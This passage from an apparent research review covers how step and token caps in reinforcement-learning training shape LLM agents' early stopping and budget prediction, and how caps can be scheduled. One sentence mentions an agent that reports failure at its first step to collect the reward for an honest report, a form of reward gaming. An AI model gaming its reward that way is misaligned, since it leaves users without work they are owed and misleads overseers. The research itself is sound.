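In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models were more likely to underestimate what they still needed than to overestimate it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Their predictions became sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth.

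The models in *BAGEN* underestimated how many tokens they would need, which would make an agent start work that it can't finish. This is almost the reverse of the error Cognition described, where Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many tokens it had left, which would make an agent hurry. An agent could make both mistakes at once, and their effects on its pace would partly cancel out.

Lin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a harness stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible.

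| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" verdicts during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column shows a share of turns rather than runs. In a long run, the model has many chances to reach a wrong verdict, and a single wrong verdict ends the run. The overall success rate, which fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, measures the harm more directly.

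The large savings seem to conflict with the finding that models recognize failure late. One likely reason is that the rule takes effect at the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that judgment a turn later. The savings also came mostly from the warehouse and software repair tasks, and were close to zero on Search-R1, where most models' runs lasted only two to four turns.

Success at a task was only weakly correlated with success at estimating its cost (about 0.35). On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at predicting whether a run would succeed. GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true cost most often, but only 44.3% of the time.

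Training helped more with the simpler judgment of whether a task was possible. On Sokoban, supervised examples raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this judgment from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges for the remaining cost improved less, containing the true value 47% of the time after further reinforcement learning, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning failed without the supervised stage, as the model either called every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Calling everything impossible resembles the behavior of the agent that reports failure on the first step because the reward for an honest report is too high.

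*BAGEN* tests agents' predictions, but the agents worked without a budget constraint and made their estimates afterwards, so the results can't show whether a model starts to rush when it expects to run out of budget.

### When a counter causes haste

In classical control, a clock helped the Hopper robot because it was accurate throughout training and testing, and the run ended when the clock reached zero. A language-model agent's counter may be wrong, or its harness may compact the context at zero and let the work continue.

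Suppose a coding agent has a patch with a 60% chance of being right. Testing and repairing it would take ten steps and raise the chance to 90%. If the counter reads 5 when 50 steps remain, the agent submits at once and gives up 0.3 in expected reward. If the counter reads 50 when only 5 remain, the agent starts testing, hits the cap before submitting and loses 0.6. Because the second error loses twice as much, an agent that can't tell how far to trust its counter has the same reason to hurry as one that doesn't know its cap.

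If the harness compacts the context when the counter reaches zero and no work is lost, testing is the better choice whatever the counter reads. The counter alone doesn't show whether the harness does this. By October 2025, Anthropic was recommending that developers tell Claude if it does, because Claude might otherwise wrap up near the limit.

Training could make the problem worse. If every low reading in training came shortly before a cutoff that scored zero, the agent would never have seen a harmless one. It might then rush whenever the reading is low, just as an agent without a counter might learn to submit by a certain turn.

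Wen's and Liu's groups tested whether a counter helps agents in controlled comparisons, but the evidence that a counter can make agents rush comes only from developers' observations, which don't include how often it happens. Cognition's fix comes closest to an experiment, because it apparently changed only the stated limit.

None of this work tests whether agents rush because low readings always preceded a cutoff in training. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same visible counter. Every run would end at zero for the first copy, while for the second the harness would often compact the context at zero and let the run continue. The test would then give both copies a low reading while plenty of room remained. If cutoffs in training cause the rushing, the first copy should skip more checks and submit earlier than the second.

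## Whether early stopping persists when the test-time budget is larger

If a short step cap in training teaches an agent to finish early, the agent should still finish early when the test cap is larger. Researchers can test this by training several versions of one model on the same tasks, each with a different cap, and running every version under several test caps. Comparing the versions under the same test cap isolates the effect of the training cap. Comparing one version's results under small and large test caps shows whether it can use the extra steps.

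Researchers need both scores and step counts to tell whether early stopping persists, because an agent that stops after three of 30 steps may have quit too soon or may have finished the task. If an agent's score stays flat as its test cap grows, it may be stopping out of habit, or it may have no useful way to continue. Making it continue after it tries to stop can help distinguish these explanations.

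### Web agents trained with 5, 10 or 20 steps

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on web-browsing agents. They built their agent on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a map service and a store's back office. At each step the agent could click, type, scroll, go back, or end the run by giving an answer. Its prompt didn't state a step limit.

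The researchers trained versions with caps of 5, 10 and 20 steps on 750 tasks and tested them on 62 others with a cap of 30. Most WebArena tasks take about six steps, so a cap of 30 is ample, but a cap of 5 is too low for many of them.

The five-step agent learned fastest at first, but its performance fell with further training. In the tests it often ended its runs too soon, although it could have continued for much longer. The 20-step agent ran longer but learned slowly. Early in training, it began to favor going back and trying random links, and it needed several rounds to recover. Longer runs in training helped in the store's back office, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

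The training method was filtered behavior cloning, which keeps only the successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. As with masking, cut-off runs never enter the update, but the method also discards runs that finish with a wrong answer, so it treats hitting the cap exactly like failing. In the earlier coding example, suppose half of the runs use the quick strategy and half the careful one. With a cap of 10 steps, about 63% of the successes come from quick runs (0.40 against 0.24), so the model imitates mostly quick work. With a cap of 30, the quick share is about 34%.

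Shen's team points out a competing explanation, which is that the five-step agent may have stopped early partly because it overfitted to a small set of short examples. A cap of 5 leaves fewer and shorter successful runs, so that agent had much less to learn from. All three versions used the same training settings, and the researchers say that a lower learning rate can soften the decline. To rule out this explanation, a trainer would have to give every version the same amount of successful data. The test set was also small, with each task worth 1.6 percentage points.

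The same team ran a larger experiment on all 812 WebArena tasks, again with 30 steps at test time. An agent trained with a cap of 10 steps solved 23.8% of the tasks, one trained with a cap of 30 solved 19.0%, and the untrained model solved 18.3%. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the scores were 59.1%, 45.2% and 55.8%, respectively. During training, the 10-step agent's runs became steadily shorter, while the 30-step agent began to browse aimlessly. The agent with shorter runs therefore performed better, even when it had three times its training cap available. Training with a long cap can fail to produce a competent agent, and comparing a short-cap agent with a badly trained long-cap one reveals little about how much early stopping reduces performance.

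### Short answers that work on familiar problems

Xue and colleagues studied the same question with single responses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to find the roots of polynomials under token caps from 128 to 4,096, then tested every version with a cap of 4,096. They used GRPO, rewarded only correct answers, and trained on 900 problems with three random seeds. The test included new polynomials and a different type of problem, arithmetic expressions with mixed operations.

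Accuracy on the polynomials peaked at a training cap of 256 and then fell slightly, while accuracy on the arithmetic kept rising up to a cap of 4,096. The researchers found the same trends when they limited each version to its own training cap during testing, so the differences came mainly from training rather than the test-time budget. The main figures give the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, and single attempts showed the same pattern.

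Under the two shortest caps, responses earned almost no reward for a long stretch. Then the average response suddenly became much shorter, and rewards began to rise at almost the same time. The model had probably been writing out steps that didn't fit within the cap, and started earning rewards only when it dropped them. Under the cap of 4,096, responses grew longer throughout training.

Xue's team prints three answers to a question about the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, whose roots are −2, −1 and 2/5. The 128-token model gives only the final number, −2, which is correct. The 256-token model writes a short paragraph that incorrectly lists the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, but still calls −2 the smallest. The 4,096-token model tests candidate roots one at a time, divides the polynomial and finds all three roots.

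The 128-token model's bare answer uses only a handful of the tokens its cap allows. A model that had learned a precise deadline could have used most of them, so this example looks more like a general habit of answering immediately.

Tight caps also reduce useful training here, but that doesn't easily explain why the 256-token model matched the 4,096-token one on polynomials and did worse on arithmetic. A shortcut that suits polynomials but not arithmetic explains both results. The caps were extreme, though. A limit of 128 tokens leaves room for about a paragraph, while developers usually train reasoning models with limits in the thousands.

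### Search agents with 4 to 32 turns

Zhao and colleagues trained search agents with caps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tool-call turns, then tested each agent at all four caps. They used Qwen3-8B and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and ran the experiment with four training methods. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, while the other three also assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions taken in similar situations in different runs, IGPO rewards a search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer, and Tree-GRPO compares runs that branch from a shared beginning.

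The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 4,125 test questions. The last column is the average number of search turns when the test cap was 32.

| Method | Training cap | Tested with 4 | Tested with 8 | Tested with 16 | Tested with 32 | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 4 | 49.49 | 49.64 | 49.30 | 49.49 | 1.73 |
| | 8 | 20.97 | 44.29 | 44.78 | 44.80 | 4.01 |
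| | 16 | 35.96 | 37.98 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 2.52 |
| | 32 | 22.12 | 39.11 | 42.84 | 43.25 | 5.40 |
| GiGPO | 4 | 47.23 | 47.40 | 47.49 | 47.26 | 1.61 |
| | 8 | 43.35 | 43.39 | 43.37 | 43.32 | 1.42 |
| | 16 | 45.01 | 45.06 | 44.96 | 44.93 | 1.55 |
| | 32 | 42.93 | 41.77 | 42.41 | 42.29 | 1.41 |
| IGPO | 4 | 49.12 | 48.72 | 48.80 | 48.89 | 3.00 |
| | 8 | 41.42 | 45.18 | 45.43 | 45.18 | 2.70 |
| | 16 | 36.79 | 42.19 | 42.21 | 42.37 | 2.95 |
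| | 32 | 39.63 | 45.04 | 44.61 | 44.89 | 2.16 |
| Tree-GRPO | 4 | 44.63 | 44.55 | 44.58 | 44.66 | 2.07 |
| | 8 | 43.30 | 44.74 | 44.68 | 44.97 | 2.04 |
| | 16 | 45.80 | 43.15 | 42.69 | 42.60 | 1.73 |
| | 32 | 42.36 | 44.05 | 44.07 | 44.29 | 2.54 |

Raising the test cap above the training cap barely changed any score. The largest gain was 0.5 points, for the Search-R1 agent trained with 8 turns, and no other gain exceeded 0.3. Agents trained with 4 turns took only 1.6 to 3.0 turns when allowed 32.

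Early stopping seems to persist here, but the training cap of 4 probably didn't cause it. Agents trained with 32 turns also used few of them, and under GiGPO they used even fewer than the agents trained with 4. The IGPO agent trained with 4 turns averaged exactly three searches under every test cap, so it may have learned to answer one turn before its deadline. But the IGPO agent trained with 16 turns averaged 2.95, so IGPO may lead to about three searches on these questions whatever the training cap.

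Also, a short cap can do little harm on these tasks. According to Zhao and colleagues, eight searches are almost always enough for these questions. For three of the four methods, an agent trained with the shortest cap has the highest score in the table.

Longer training caps didn't help. Raising the cap from 4 turns to 32 in both training and testing lowered Search-R1's score by 6.2 points, GiGPO's by 4.9 and IGPO's by 4.2, while Tree-GRPO's stayed about level. Zhao's team attributes this to unstable training on long runs. The Search-R1 agent trained with 16 turns scored below those trained with 8 and 32, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were also large. In another of the team's experiments, changing only the batch size moved Search-R1's score from 49.49 to 43.07, about as much as changing the cap did. The standard limit of 4,096 response tokens would also leave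 an average of only 128 tokens per turn in a 32-turn run, so the 32-turn cap may rarely have been what ended a run.

The biggest losses in the table occur when the test cap is below the training cap. When limited to 4 turns at test time, the Search-R1 agent trained with 32 turns dropped from 43.25 to 22.12, and the one trained with 8 dropped from 44.29 to 20.97. The scores of GiGPO's agents, which rarely searched more than twice, barely changed.

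### What agents learn from the later part of a run

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied the opposite mismatch, in which the test-time budget is smaller than the training cap. They compared Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes (FrozenLake), writing code over several turns (DeepCoder-MT), using tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). They trained each model with one fixed cap and tested it with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that cap. The prompt stated the total budget and the turns remaining.

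The table shows how many percentage points GRPO training added to Qwen3-8B's score. The score is the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task | Training cap in turns | 25% of cap | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | −2.1 | +9.3 | +15.8 | +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | −11.3 | +2.9 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| BFCL | 24 | −1.0 | +4.3 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
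| InterCode-SQL | 10 | −2.8 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |

With a quarter of the training cap, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on every task. Models trained with two other algorithms, PPO and GiGPO, still beat the untrained model on FrozenLake at this cap but also did worse on DeepCoder-MT. The agents could read how many turns they had left, so a lack of information doesn't explain the losses. They had only trained with the full cap, and stating a smaller one wasn't enough to change how they worked.

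None of the test caps exceeded the training cap, so this experiment can't show whether an agent still stops early when given a larger budget. It does suggest what an agent fails to learn if its training runs are too short. Zhu and colleagues put trained and untrained Qwen3-4B models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those shares rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After such mistakes, the trained model completed 51.3% of FrozenLake games, and the untrained model completed 38.6%.

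Reinforcement learning thus improved recovery from errors more than ordinary steps, and the trained model's advantage appeared late in its runs. A short cap during training leaves few chances to practice recovery. An agent limited to five steps per training run would seldom make a mistake, notice it and still succeed, so it would have little experience to draw on at step 15 of a longer run.

### Reasoning models beyond their training budget

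In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning models use more tokens in a single response than their training allowed. They gave several open models 32,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 math competition, roughly 1.5 to 2 times the models' training caps. Accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Language models typically learn to handle contexts two to four times longer than these caps before reasoning training begins, so a hard limit on context length is unlikely to explain the plateau.

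Coding agents can show a similar plateau. Together AI's team found that *DeepSWE* gained at most 2% from extending its context beyond 32,000 tokens. But that figure comes from a single trained agent, and an agent that has usually submitted its patch by that point can't gain much from a longer context, whatever cap it trained under.

Setlur's team then trained a small model on the same easy math problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token version did best when the test also allowed 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000, and it tended to stop early with a wrong answer. The 8,000-token version made the best use of a larger test budget. With 16,000 tokens at test time, it even beat the version trained with 16,000. The researchers attribute this to the noisier training updates that come with long responses.

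This is the clearest evidence that a short cap can cause early stopping that persists when the test-time budget is larger. The versions trained on the same problems with the same algorithm, and the trainer penalized responses that might have succeeded if they had continued past 4,000 tokens. The effect also depended on how hard the problems were. Under an 8,000-token cap, training on hard problems made responses too short. A model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with a 32,000-token budget, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones.

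Setlur and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose a language model makes up to k independent guesses at an answer, each wrong with probability p, and always recognizes a correct one. It fails only if all k guesses are wrong:

P(success) = 1 − pᵏ

Training can lower p, the chance that a guess fails, or raise k, the number of guesses the model makes. If the cap leaves room for only one guess, training can only lower p. Suppose it lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6. The model then succeeds 40% of the time, and extra tokens don't help because it stops after one guess. A second model, trained with room for five guesses, still has p = 0.9 but has learned to keep guessing. It succeeds 41% of the time at its training budget, about as often as the first model, and 88% of the time with room for 20 guesses.

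More guesses help only a model that can recognize a correct answer. One study tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In the Countdown puzzle, the model is better at checking an equation than at finding one. After training with 500 to 1,000 tokens, it kept improving when it had 8 to 16 times as many at test time. On multiplication of long numbers, which the model seldom checks, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. Extra tokens also helped on multiplication after the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions that verify intermediate steps.

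Short training runs can therefore prepare a model for much longer work. The Countdown model can continue by repeating something it has already practised, like the robot that trained in 200-step runs and hopped for a million steps.

How the trainer scores *finished* responses also affects early stopping. If a response ends within the cap with a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ended the response. On Countdown, this shifted probability towards continuing with another check. When Setlur's team removed these negative updates, the number of attempts and response length levelled off, and doubling the test budget helped less on hard math problems. Penalties for wrong answers can therefore discourage early stopping, while penalties for cut-off responses encourage it. Shen's web agents imitated only successful runs, so no update directly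 discouraged a premature answer, which may be another reason the five-step agent stopped so readily.

The team trained its final model in stages with caps of up to 16,000 tokens, and the model still improved when it had 32,000 at test time. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5% for the Qwen3-1.7B model it started from.

### Making the agent continue

If an agent stops out of habit, its results should improve when something prevents it from stopping. Shen and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 before doing any training of their own. Whenever the agent gave an answer, the harness prompted it to look at the page again and either confirm the answer or continue the task.

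On the 62 WebArena tasks, one such check raised the success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%, and repeated checks raised it to at least 28%. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time after the first check. In one task, the agent was supposed to change an address, but it declared the work complete after seeing the right address in an address book. After the check, it noticed the mistake and changed the address.

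These gains are small, since four points on 62 tasks is between two and three tasks. They also come from a model that Shen's team had not yet trained under any cap, so some early stopping existed before the experiment's own training began. A gain from forced continuation is therefore not enough to show that a cap caused the model to stop early.

The type of extra work mattered, because opening another page gives the agent new information, whereas more thinking only rearranges what it already has. The researchers also made the agent think longer before each action by adding phrases such as "Wait, let me think deeper". One such phrase per step raised the success rate to 24.8%, and with more phrases the rate levelled off at about 26%. The agent changed only 15% of its actions, mostly by reordering parts of the task. Choosing each action by a vote among several samples gave a success rate of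 25.0% in its basic form and used the most tokens.

Too many checks made the agent worse. It sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, which may explain why its score on map tasks fell. Whether a check helps depends on how often the agent is already right. Suppose a check corrects 5% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. An agent with a success rate of 23.8% would gain about 2.6 percentage points, because most of its answers are wrong, while an agent with a success rate of 80% would lose 3. Repeated checks also help less over time, because the errors that remain are harder to correct and each check can still spoil right answers.

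Forcing a reasoning model to continue has similar limits, because it can't give the model the skill of checking an answer and finding a better one. Setlur's team compared their final model with a method that appends "Wait" two to eight times when a response is about to end. Their model made better use of extra tokens without any such prompt.

Shen and colleagues also applied re-checks to agents from a training run in which the cap rose from 10 to 30 steps. The checks helped most early in training, when the agents were more inclined to stop too soon, and less after they had learned to run longer. This is consistent with early stopping being a habit that training on longer runs corrects, although the later agents had also had more training overall.

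The researchers didn't use re-checks on the agent trained with a fixed cap of five steps, so its early stops have two possible explanations. If a simple prompt had brought it level with the 20-step agent, that would have meant it had the necessary skills but wasn't using them. No change would have meant that it had probably never learned what to do after step 5. The same question applies to Xue's 128-token model, which may still be able to solve a polynomial step by step if something makes it start.

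### From small models to frontier models

Training under a tight cap can leave a model with a habit of stopping early, at least in some tasks. The clearest evidence comes from models with fewer than two billion parameters, and the largest model that these researchers trained under different caps has 12 billion. Nobody outside the companies that make the strongest commercial agents can compare versions of one model trained with different caps, so it is unknown whether those agents learn the same habit. Such a habit could explain the early stops on AutoLab and FrontierSWE, but several other causes could explain them equally well.

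The effect may be weaker in frontier models. A more capable model needs fewer steps for the same task, so a cap that cuts off most of a small model's careful runs may rarely cut off those of a stronger one. Its training probably also covers tasks of many lengths, which makes it less likely to learn one fixed stopping point. But developers also give stronger models harder tasks, and the effect depends on how tight the cap is for those tasks. Greater size also did not help in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. On DeepCoder-MT at a quarter of the training cap, GRPO training lowered the four-billion-parameter model's score by 4.8 points and the eight-billion-parameter model's by 11.3.

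Frontier agents may also face a larger increase in budget from training to use. The web agents went from 5 steps to 30, the search agents from 4 turns to 32, and Xue's smallest model from 128 tokens to 4,096, a factor of 32. FrontierSWE gives an agent up to 20 hours. If an agent's training episodes lasted 20 minutes, as *DeepSWE*'s timeout allowed, that would be 60 times as long. None of these experiments tests an agent with tools on an increase that large.

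## Choosing the cap and changing it during training

A short cap can teach an agent to stop early, but a large one can also hurt performance. Web agents that Shen and colleagues trained with a fixed cap of 30 steps did worse than those trained with a cap of 10, even though both had 30 steps in testing. A large cap is most harmful early in training, when the agent is still weak, so several groups now start with a small cap and raise it.

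### What goes wrong with a large cap

The first problem with a high cap is that failed runs use more steps, because an agent that has lost its way often keeps going until the cap stops it. Suppose a weak agent solves 10% of its tasks, in about six steps each, and reaches the cap on the rest. With a cap of 10, 100 runs take about 960 steps and produce ten successes. With a cap of 30, they take about 2,760 steps. Unless the higher cap leads to more successes, each success takes nearly three times as many steps.

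A large cap also makes the reward less informative, because one number covers more actions. Suppose a task needs six steps, and the agent takes 14 useless ones before it succeeds. That run would fail under a cap of 10, but under a cap of 20 it counts as a success, and training that imitates successful runs teaches the model all 20 actions. This is probably how Shen's 20-step agent came to favor random links. Group-relative training also gives every action in a run equal credit, although failed runs with the same useless steps discourage them.

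Wandering then makes later runs longer and their rewards even noisier. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on web, search, game, household and science tasks. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Elastic Horizon* builds on this work, report that Xi's team found training quickly collapsed when it allowed a large number of turns from the start.

### Raising the cap on a schedule

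Xi's team responded with ScalingInter-RL, which starts with few turns and allows more as training goes on. The agent first learns basic skills on tasks it can finish quickly. Later it gets room to plan, recover from mistakes and try harder tasks. Xi and colleagues describe the rise as a series of stages, while Zhang and colleagues write it as a steady climb:

K_t = min(K_min + δt, K_max)

Here K_t is the cap at training step t. In Zhang's version it starts at 10 and grows by δ = 0.2 per step, so it rises by one turn every five steps and reaches its maximum of 50 at step 200, when training ends. Xi and colleagues report that their training raised open models such as the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by an average of 33.65 points. That figure includes the effect of reinforcement learning itself, so it is weak evidence of how much the schedule helped.

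Shen's team compared two schedules for web agents. With i counting rounds of training from 1, they are

K_i = min(K_min + i − 1, K_max) (additive)

K_i = min(K_min · i, K_max) (multiplicative)

With a minimum cap of 10 steps and a maximum of 30, the additive schedule goes 10, 11, 12 and so on, while the multiplicative schedule goes 10, 20, 30 and then stays at 30. After ten rounds, the agent trained on the additive schedule solved 29.50% of the 62 WebArena test tasks, and the agent trained on the multiplicative schedule solved 32.25%.

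Despite its name, the multiplicative schedule also raises the cap by a fixed amount, ten steps per round instead of one. The additive agent had reached a cap of only 19 when training stopped, and its average cap was 14.5, compared with 27 for the multiplicative agent. So the experiment compares a slow rise with a fast one, and the agent on the slow schedule never trained on long episodes. The 2.75-point gap between them also amounts to fewer than two tasks.

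The larger experiment gives better evidence for raising the cap. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training cap | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

On WebArena, the rising cap was 10 steps for one round, 20 for two rounds and 30 for the remaining seven. The agent therefore spent most of its training under a cap of 30, which had worked badly when used from the start. Three rounds with lower caps were apparently enough to make the longer runs useful.

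On WebVoyager, the agent's runs got shorter at first, then longer again once the cap reached 30. The agent also went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. One task asked for the baking temperature of an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent stuck to the first recipe it found. Later, it gave up on one recipe because of a pop-up and on another because the recipe listed no temperature, then found a third that met every condition.

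The improvement was uneven across sites. On the recipe site, the agent trained with the rising cap scored 57.1%, compared with 25.7% for the fixed cap of 10. But it scored lower than the fixed cap on Amazon (48.3% to 74.1%) and GitHub (45.2% to 70.9%). These figures are rough because each site had only about 33 tasks. Shen's team attributed the losses to the agent sometimes leaving a site to search on Bing when the site's own filters would have worked better. Longer runs also didn't reliably teach the agent to check its work. In one case, it noted that a repository dated from 2021, not 2022 as the task required, but submitted it anyway.

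### Letting successful runs set the cap

A schedule needs a maximum, which the trainer has to guess. *Elastic Horizon* instead adjusts the cap after every training step, using the lengths of recent successful runs:

1. Keep the lengths of the last 100 successful runs. Until there are at least 20, leave the cap alone.
2. Find their 90th percentile, P90, the length within which 90% of them finished.
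3. Add a *headroom* of ten steps to get a target, and keep the target between 5 and 50.
4. Move the cap a tenth of the way to the target.

As a formula, with the limits on the target left out:

K_{t+1} = 0.9 · K_t + 0.1 · (P90 + 10)

Suppose the cap is 20 and 90% of recent successes took 18 steps or fewer. The target is 28, and the new cap is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28 = 20.8. If the cap had been 50 with the same successes, it would have fallen to 47.8. Unlike a schedule, this rule can lower a cap that started too high.

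The paper's full listing of the algorithm rounds the result down, which would turn 20.8 back into 20. But the trainer probably kept the fraction, because Zhang's team reports final caps such as 28.1. If the trainer had discarded the fraction at every update, a headroom of ten could have raised the cap only when about a tenth of the successes used every available step.

#### Where larger caps stop helping

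Zhang and colleagues trained separate agents with fixed caps from 10 to 80 to find out how large a cap is useful. They used AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, and BFCL, a test of function calls over several turns. On AppWorld, the seven-billion-parameter model's best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 to about 60% with a cap of 30. Results were similar for caps from 30 to 60 on AppWorld and from 20 to 50 on BFCL.

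The lower end of each plateau is more informative than the upper end. According to the paper, both benchmarks stop runs at 50 steps. If that rule applied here, caps of 60 and 80 had the same effect as a cap of 50.

#### Comparison with schedules

The next table gives average success rates over eight attempts per task, in percent. The ± values are standard deviations over three random seeds, and appear only for the smaller model because the team didn't have the resources to run three seeds on the larger one. The stepped schedule is Zhang's version of Shen's method, with a higher maximum.

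| Training cap | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.49 ± 2.14 | 66.87 ± 1.83 | 56.57 | 68.80 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.14 ± 3.07 | 60.37 ± 4.52 | 65.78 | 64.12 |
| Stepped: 15, 20, 30, 50 | 37.28 ± 2.91 | 55.75 ± 3.68 | 60.08 | 70.54 |
| Steady rise from 10 to 50 | 36.18 ± 2.53 | 69.12 ± 2.15 | 67.54 | 70.17 |
| *Elastic Horizon* | 39.47 ± 2.38 | 71.62 ± 1.96 | 77.85 | 73.62 |

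A fixed cap of 50 works better than a fixed cap of 15 on the AppWorld benchmark but worse on BFCL. Raising the cap steadily works better than either fixed cap in every column, which is the most consistent evidence for a gradual increase.

The evidence for *Elastic Horizon* over a steadily rising cap is weaker. With the smaller model, it leads by 3.3 points on AppWorld and 2.5 on BFCL, not much more than the variation between seeds. With the larger model, it leads by ten points on AppWorld, but each method was run only once.

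The saving in compute may matter more. The smaller model needed 28% fewer tokens to reach a 50% success rate on AppWorld than with a fixed cap of 50. In that comparison, the two methods had nearly the same peak success rates, 56.87% and 56.49%.

#### Can the cap hide the runs it should learn from?

*Elastic Horizon* uses successful runs to estimate how many steps the agent needs. A run stopped by the cap cannot succeed, so a cap that is too low prevents the longer successes that would show it should be raised. The headroom is meant to avoid this by keeping the cap slightly above the number of steps that recent successful runs needed.

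Without headroom, the cap can only shrink, because the 90th percentile can't stay above it. In Zhang's test, the cap fell to 6.8 steps and the success rate to 15.35%. With a headroom of ten, the cap keeps rising as long as the 90th percentile is less than ten steps below it. This was enough for a run on AppWorld that started with a cap of 10 to climb into the plateau.

But the headroom is too small if one strategy needs over ten more steps than another. Suppose nearly all successes come from a quick strategy that submits at step 8, so the cap settles at 18. A careful strategy that needs at least 25 steps can't succeed under that cap, so its runs never enter the record and nothing raises the cap. This can happen even if the cap starts at 50. If the agent falls into the habit of submitting early, the rule lowers the cap in response to the short runs, and the careful strategy no longer has enough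 steps to succeed.

AppWorld seems to have no such gap, since its successful runs varied widely in length. Halfway through training, their median was 14 steps, their 90th percentile was 37 and the longest took 50. But these figures also suggest that the cap stopped some runs that would have succeeded. A 90th percentile of 37 gives a target cap of 47, yet the cap ended at 28.1, which corresponds to a 90th percentile of about 18 steps. Either the agent became much faster or its longer runs were no longer counted as successes because the cap ended them too early. The loss in score was probably small, because a fixed cap of 30 already reached the plateau.

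The success rate also depended on the headroom, and ten may have been a lucky choice. A headroom of 15 led to almost the same final cap, 28.7, but a success rate of 25.87% instead of 39.47%. Zhang and colleagues say that such gaps are comparable to the variation between seeds, but this one is more than five times the standard deviation they report. The cap also still varied over the last 50 training steps, with a standard deviation of 12.8.

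### From 25 turns to 75

Tai and colleagues raised the cap by hand in *Long-MDR*, their project on web-research agents. The cap was 25 tool turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. The agent's average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7, still below the first cap, so the larger caps mainly affected a minority of long runs.

Those runs seem to have been worthwhile. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of visual browsing questions, the final agent scored 42.3% in validation with 75 turns and 35.7% in the main evaluation with 50, so the last rise in the validation curve may come partly from a larger turn budget in validation.

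For comparison, Tai's team trained one agent with a cap of 75 turns from the start. Its early validation scores were about the same as those of an agent with a cap of 25, and then they fell. This run used *distillation* throughout, in which a stronger model scores each token the agent writes and training favors the tokens it prefers. The main run also used distillation but switched it off after five steps. The agent with a cap of 25 and continued distillation also got worse, so distillation could explain both declines, and the comparison isn't clear evidence against a large initial cap. It does support the conclusion that 50 extra turns brought little early benefit for the extra computation.

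The main run's later gains have a second possible cause. After progress stalled, the team resumed training from the step 20 checkpoint with settings that encourage more varied behavior. Tai and colleagues also subtract 0.1 from the reward of a failed run with fewer than three tool calls, which directly discourages giving up immediately.

### Fitting more steps under the same token cap

Raising the step cap doesn't help an agent that runs out of context first. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results in web research were typically five to ten times as long as the agent's own text, and that a 32,000-token context filled up after 10 to 15 turns. The models were often still searching for the answer when they reached the context limit.

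Their system, DeepMiner, addresses this by deleting old tool results and keeping everything the agent wrote. When five results have accumulated, it replaces the oldest with a short note that the agent can run the tool again if needed. Suppose each turn adds 250 tokens from the agent and 2,000 from a tool. A context of 32,000 tokens then holds 14 turns. If only the last five results stay in full, they take up 10,000 tokens, and the remaining 22,000 can hold the agent's text from 88 turns, ignoring the short notes. In practice, DeepMiner reaches nearly 100 turns.

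Tang's team tested the idea on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, without any further training. The table shows its accuracy on BrowseComp.

| Treatment of old tool results | 32k tokens | 64k tokens | 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 9.0% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Summarize with another model | 10.0% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| Delete all but the most recent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

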